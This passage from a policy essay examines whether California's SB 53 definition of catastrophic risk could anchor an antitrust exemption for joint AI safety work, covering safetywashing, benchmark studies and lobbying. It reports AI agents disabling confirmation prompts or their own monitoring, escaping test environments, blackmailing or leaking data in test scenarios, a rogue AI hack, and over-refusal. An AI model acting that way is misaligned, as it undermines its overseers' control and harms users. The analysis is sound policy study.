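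The industry had some influence on the legislators. According to the findings at the start of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, the major developers had made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" before the law required them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill. But the successive drafts are public, so anyone can see what the legislators removed, which would not be possible with a private contract.

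Large developers already have to organise their frameworks around catastrophic risk, so they could reuse their capability thresholds and testing records in a joint project. Outsiders can also compare what a company does with what it has published. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. The accusation may be wrong, but the group could make it only because OpenAI's commitments were public.

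SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If three developers announced that a project was reducing catastrophic risk when they were using it to improve their products, they could face a penalty in California as well as an antitrust suit. The rule might not apply if they instead described the project's purpose with a term they had invented for their contract.

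### Smaller and slower harms

If Congress exempted joint work on catastrophic risk and left everything else to ordinary antitrust law, a project on nerve agents would be clearly permitted, but a project on chatbots that encourage self-harm would not. A busy lawyer would approve the nerve agent project sooner, and managers who want results might move staff and money to it. In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, LawAI considered risk-averse company lawyers unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary employees of rival companies without guidance or a safe harbour. If that is right, an exemption for one subject would leave joint work on the others about as restricted as it is now.

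The gap in coverage follows from the wording of SB 53. The loss of funding is a prediction that nobody can test until an exemption exists. The Hugging Face attack shows how easily a definition can miss a serious event. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener has called the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI now wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI uses this term for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. As reported, the proposal sets no minimum number of victims, which is sensible because such an attack may injure nobody.

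Some evidence also suggests that diffuse harms need more work. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights in people's lives, gave 15 models six scores each, with higher scores for safer or better answers. No model scored above 3.07 on social harm, while the highest score on comprehension was 4.41. Social harm was the lowest score for 11 of the models. These results give no reason to neglect diffuse harms, though one benchmark cannot show how companies should divide their budgets.

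The best reply to this concern is that an exemption does not prohibit the projects it leaves out. Under existing law, companies can share a tool for detecting suicidal users with little antitrust risk. Congress could also state that courts should draw no conclusion from a project being left out. This answers most of the worry about shared tools, but it is less convincing for projects that require access to unreleased models, where the lack of protection would matter more.

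### "Evading control" and training that sells

SB 53 does not define "evading the control of its frontier developer or user," so a broad reading could include a lot of ordinary product development.

Suppose Google and OpenAI jointly train office agents to complete 40-step tasks. An agent that forgets a step has only made a mistake, but one that disables a confirmation prompt to finish faster is harder to classify, because it has got around a control in the ordinary sense of the word, and fixing the problem could also help the companies sell more agents.

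They could also cite real evidence that better agents are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers on long tasks, found that models with stronger instruction-following generally behaved more safely, most clearly among proprietary models. But open-weight models still relied on unverified assumptions and often gave in to users who steered them toward harm, and the paper concluded that capability provides only part of the safety benefit. It also excluded runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so the result concerns safety more than reliability.

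The phrase can be read broadly, but the claim that companies would exploit it is a prediction. The rest of the definition limits how far they could go, because the evasion must also create a risk of harm above SB 53's casualty or damage threshold. An office agent that skips a confirmation prompt in a spreadsheet rarely creates such a risk. The casualty threshold therefore keeps much commercial research out of the definition, along with smaller harms, and a reform that removed it would have to replace it with another limit.

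### Capability research under a safety label

Companies could also use the term "safety research" for work that mainly makes models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) suggests three reasons this happens. People assume that work by a safety team is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from funders who care about safety. An antitrust exemption for joint safety work would give companies another reason to do this.

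For example, two developers might pay scientists to write thousands of very difficult physics and biology questions, then use them to improve their models. They could call this research on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. The questions are useful for that research, but learning to answer them also makes a model more capable.

To find out how common this overlap is, Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with general capability across 27 base models and 26 chat models. They collected each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and standardised them to a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighting of those benchmarks that best captured the differences between models. For model *i*, the capability score was (B · PC1)<sub>i</sub>,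 where B is the table of standardised results and PC1 is the list of weights. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results.

Finally, they ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, zero means no consistent relationship, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They treated anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other.

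| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
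| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. QuALITY and GPQA were both used in scalable oversight research, so the two developers in the example could have reported progress on an established safety benchmark just by training a more capable model.

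The results also suggest that companies could more easily relabel joint product development as safety work under the "evading control" part of SB 53's definition than under the part on weapons. Almost anything that makes a model more useful can improve its MT-Bench score, and MT-Bench measures alignment with what people want, which is close to the idea of control. Making a model know more biology cannot improve its WMDP score, because that knowledge counts as dangerous on the benchmark.

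The models behind these figures are now old, and a correlation does not prove that an improvement is false, since a more capable model may really avoid more mistakes. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

### Newer evidence on safety benchmarks

Later studies confirm the overlap but make it harder to generalize about safety and capability. In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring doubts about whether they measure what they are meant to measure. Two studies from 2026 examined this problem with new tests.

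Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. They checked whether benchmarks on the same subject ranked models similarly. Capability benchmarks usually did, but safety benchmarks often did not. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other benchmarks on the same subject. More capable models tended to do worse on the privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks.

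Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests were an exception. Models that did well on them tended to refuse harmless requests too, and so did badly on benchmarks for over-refusal. A joint project that reported only how often a model refused could therefore mistake excessive caution for progress.

Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's format can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge often ranked models alike even when they tested different things. The overall findings held for models released before and after October 2024. The researchers do not treat disagreement between safety benchmarks as proof of bad design, since "safety" may include several different qualities.

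Agents show a similar pattern. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. General knowledge correlated strongly (0.71) with a measure that gave equal weight to recognizing safe and unsafe records, but weakly (0.16) with the ability to recognize safe ones.

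Wang and colleagues found no trade-off between recognizing safe records and refusing to carry out harmful tasks when they compared 18 models, although a comparison of only seven had suggested one, with a correlation of −0.64. More knowledgeable models completed more customer-service tasks but were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. These relationships are uncertain because each model ran only once on each benchmark and the samples were small.

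*HEARSAYBENCH* more recently compared models within the same family. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.09 points lower on its average for avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm. On this benchmark at least, developers could not expect general improvements to solve the safety problem.

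To decide whether safety work is really capability research, a court would have to look at the particular project and how the companies measured success. It could not use these studies to classify a whole field, such as ethics or agent safety, as capability research.

Companies have already misused safety metrics in contexts unrelated to antitrust law. Ren and colleagues criticized Google DeepMind for reporting results on bias questions that mostly tracked capability, and that their creators had intended as a point of comparison. Desai and colleagues found that developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias benchmark, although it is more closely related to reasoning than to bias. But nobody has shown that developers relabelled a joint project to avoid antitrust law.

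Companies may have little reason to label joint capability research as safety work, because the research-venture statute already protects much of it. They would be more tempted if the new exemption removed damages altogether, since the existing statute only reduces them. In that case, an exclusive-purpose test like the one in the Schiff–Banks bill would help, although mixed motives are hard to judge.

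### Admitting that a model is dangerous

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material". Suppose Anthropic joins a project "to reduce catastrophic risk from our unreleased models", and criminals later use one of those models to make a nerve agent. The victims' lawyers could argue that Anthropic had admitted in writing that the danger was foreseeable. To avoid this, Anthropic's lawyers might keep it out of the project or ask researchers to write vaguer reports, which would be less useful to the other companies.

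The wording of SB 53 makes the admission weaker than it first seems. Developers must describe how they identify capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk and how they use third parties to assess "the potential for" one, so a company can look for a danger without conceding that it exists. All large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so taking part in a joint test would add little to what they have already said. Promising to "mitigate" a risk comes closer to an admission than promising to "assess" it, because it implies that the risk exists.

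Disclosure is a more practical concern. If the joint test formed part of an assessment under Anthropic's framework, Anthropic would have to publish a summary of the results when it deployed the model. If the assessment concerned internal use, Anthropic would normally send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months. California exempts these summaries from public-records requests, but a plaintiff could still ask a court to order Anthropic to produce its own copy.

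If Anthropic told a court that a project dealt with catastrophic risk but told customers that its models posed none, the Attorney General might also call one of the statements misleading under the rule on false statements. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect a company that tested a model, found no danger and reported this accurately, but it would not protect a company that had found a danger and denied it.

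Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The agreement is only alleged, and showing that the companies wanted one would not prove that it exists.

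In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, claiming the company had tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the law on unfair or fraudulent business practices. If OpenAI had described the same models as a catastrophic risk in a document, that document would be useful evidence of what it knew.

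It is still a prediction that a plaintiff would use a company's participation in joint safety work as an admission. Avoiding the work would also carry legal risk, because if the company's model later caused a disaster, the plaintiff would ask why it had refused to take part in a test that its rivals had joined.

### Who may join

California's SB 53 imposes duties only on developers above certain thresholds, partly to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to its findings. If Congress used the same thresholds for an antitrust exemption, it would exclude the smaller companies that California meant to protect.

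The definition of catastrophic risk causes only part of this problem, because it specifies whose model creates the risk but not who may help reduce it. A startup could join Google in a study of Google's frontier model, but two startups could not rely on the definition to study their own smaller models together. If Congress went further and allowed only "large frontier developers" to cooperate, the startup could not join Google either, which would hurt the companies that need help most. Felstead lists sharing computing power as a possible form of cooperation partly because it would let smaller developers run more safety tests.

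California's yearly review could shrink the group further. If it led the Legislature to raise the revenue threshold to $2 billion, a company with $1 billion in revenue could lose its protection in the middle of a project, even though its model was no less dangerous.

The larger companies could also gain influence over their rivals. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can affect when a competitor's model passes it. For example, three large developers might agree on a test that costs $5 million to run. They could afford to repeat it for every model, but a startup might release fewer models or none. The argument about incentives is plausible, but the article does not show that any developer has done this.

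Exclusive groups already exist without a statutory definition. The Frontier Model Forum has no startup members, but Just Security notes that SpaceXAI is not a member either, so size cannot be the only explanation. A revenue threshold would probably worsen the imbalance.

The best argument for limiting joint safety work to a small group of companies is security, since a collection of questions about making pathogens should not go to every company that asks for it. But revenue is a poor measure of how well a company keeps secrets. A startup with five careful employees may be a better partner than a large company that lets hundreds of people read the questions.

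### Lobbying in two directions

Developers benefit from a narrow definition when it imposes duties on them and from a broad one when it protects them, as the Illinois liability bill showed. If one term did both, they would have reasons to lobby both for narrowing it and for broadening it. Safety groups would also have conflicting interests. They might want California to lower the threshold from 50 victims to 10, but the change could also allow competing developers to make more agreements at customers' expense.

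The two pressures might balance each other, because a company that asked for wider protection would also have to accept wider duties. This is one of the better arguments for using a single definition, but it works only if the added duties cost about as much as the added protection is worth. A large developer already employs people to write its framework and assess its models, so adding another kind of harm might cost little, while protection from triple damages could be worth far more. The largest companies would then have good reason to support a broad definition, and smaller developers that expected to reach the thresholds would have less to gain.

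Lobbyists first tried to weaken SB 53's duties, and OpenAI later lobbied to strengthen them. OpenAI may have changed its position for reasons other than antitrust protection. The Hugging Face attack had embarrassed the company, and Engadget reports that it also sees state laws as a possible basis for a national standard. SB 53's definition offers no antitrust protection, so lobbying to expand it for that purpose remains a prediction.

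FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is reasonably suspicious of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, but that does not mean every expansion of a safety law is a trick. A legislature can judge a proposed duty on its merits if it decides separately whether the same wording should also exempt anyone.

### Repairs that keep the statutory term

Congress could adopt SB 53's list of dangerous conduct without the casualty threshold. The law might then let developers work together to study and reduce expert-level help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and the other listed conduct, however small the harm. Companies could investigate a model that gives instructions for a poison that could kill one family, or an agent that escaped a test environment without injuring anyone. They would also no longer have to describe their models as a "foreseeable and material" risk.

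Without the threshold, "evading control" could cover almost any office agent that disobeys an instruction. Congress could limit the phrase to conduct that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, correct or shut down a model, which is close to the wording of the Schiff–Banks bill. The definition would then cover work to stop an agent from turning off its own monitoring, but not work to teach it to format a spreadsheet properly.

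The threshold should probably stay for pacing agreements. Without it, three developers could delay their models for six months because the models might enable minor theft. The public loses little if a joint test concerns a small harm. But a delay keeps products from customers, so it makes sense to require a more serious reason for it. Congress could therefore use the list alone for research and information sharing, and the full definition, including the threshold, for agreements that hold back a model.

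Congress could also separate the topic of the work from who may take part. The U.S. Senate bill already does this by limiting the purpose of the work but not the size of the developers. An exemption based on SB 53 could do the same if it replaced "frontier model" with "artificial intelligence model" in the list of routes. Without that change, a startup could join the work but could not study its own small model.

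Members would need some other way to decide whom to admit. They could publish their security requirements, accept any company that met them, and give written reasons to any company they excluded. Mondaq similarly advises companies to adopt safeguards on participation and to consider whether a project could exclude rivals. For the most dangerous material, members could have an outside laboratory run the test and give a startup its results without showing it the questions.

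The exemption could also reduce the danger of admitting too much by stating that joining a project is not evidence that a company's model poses a catastrophic risk. This rule should cover only the decision to join. If it also covered test results, a developer could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and hide the evidence from its victims.

Relabelling is harder to prevent by changing the definition. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and a joint project could follow that advice. To judge a new training method, the companies could apply it to one model and publish its safety and capability scores before and after. If jailbreaks became much rarer while the model's science scores barely changed, that would be good evidence that the method improved safety. If both safety and science scores rose, the result would be less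 clear, but it would not prove the companies had been dishonest.

An exemption could also specify the 2025 text of SB 53, so that a later change in the duties California imposes would not automatically change what rivals may do together. This would remove much of the reason to lobby in Sacramento for antitrust protection. But Congress would have to update the exemption if a new danger appeared.

None of these fixes would cover chatbots that encourage self-harm. Congress could add a separate route for joint safety work on them or leave that work to ordinary antitrust law.
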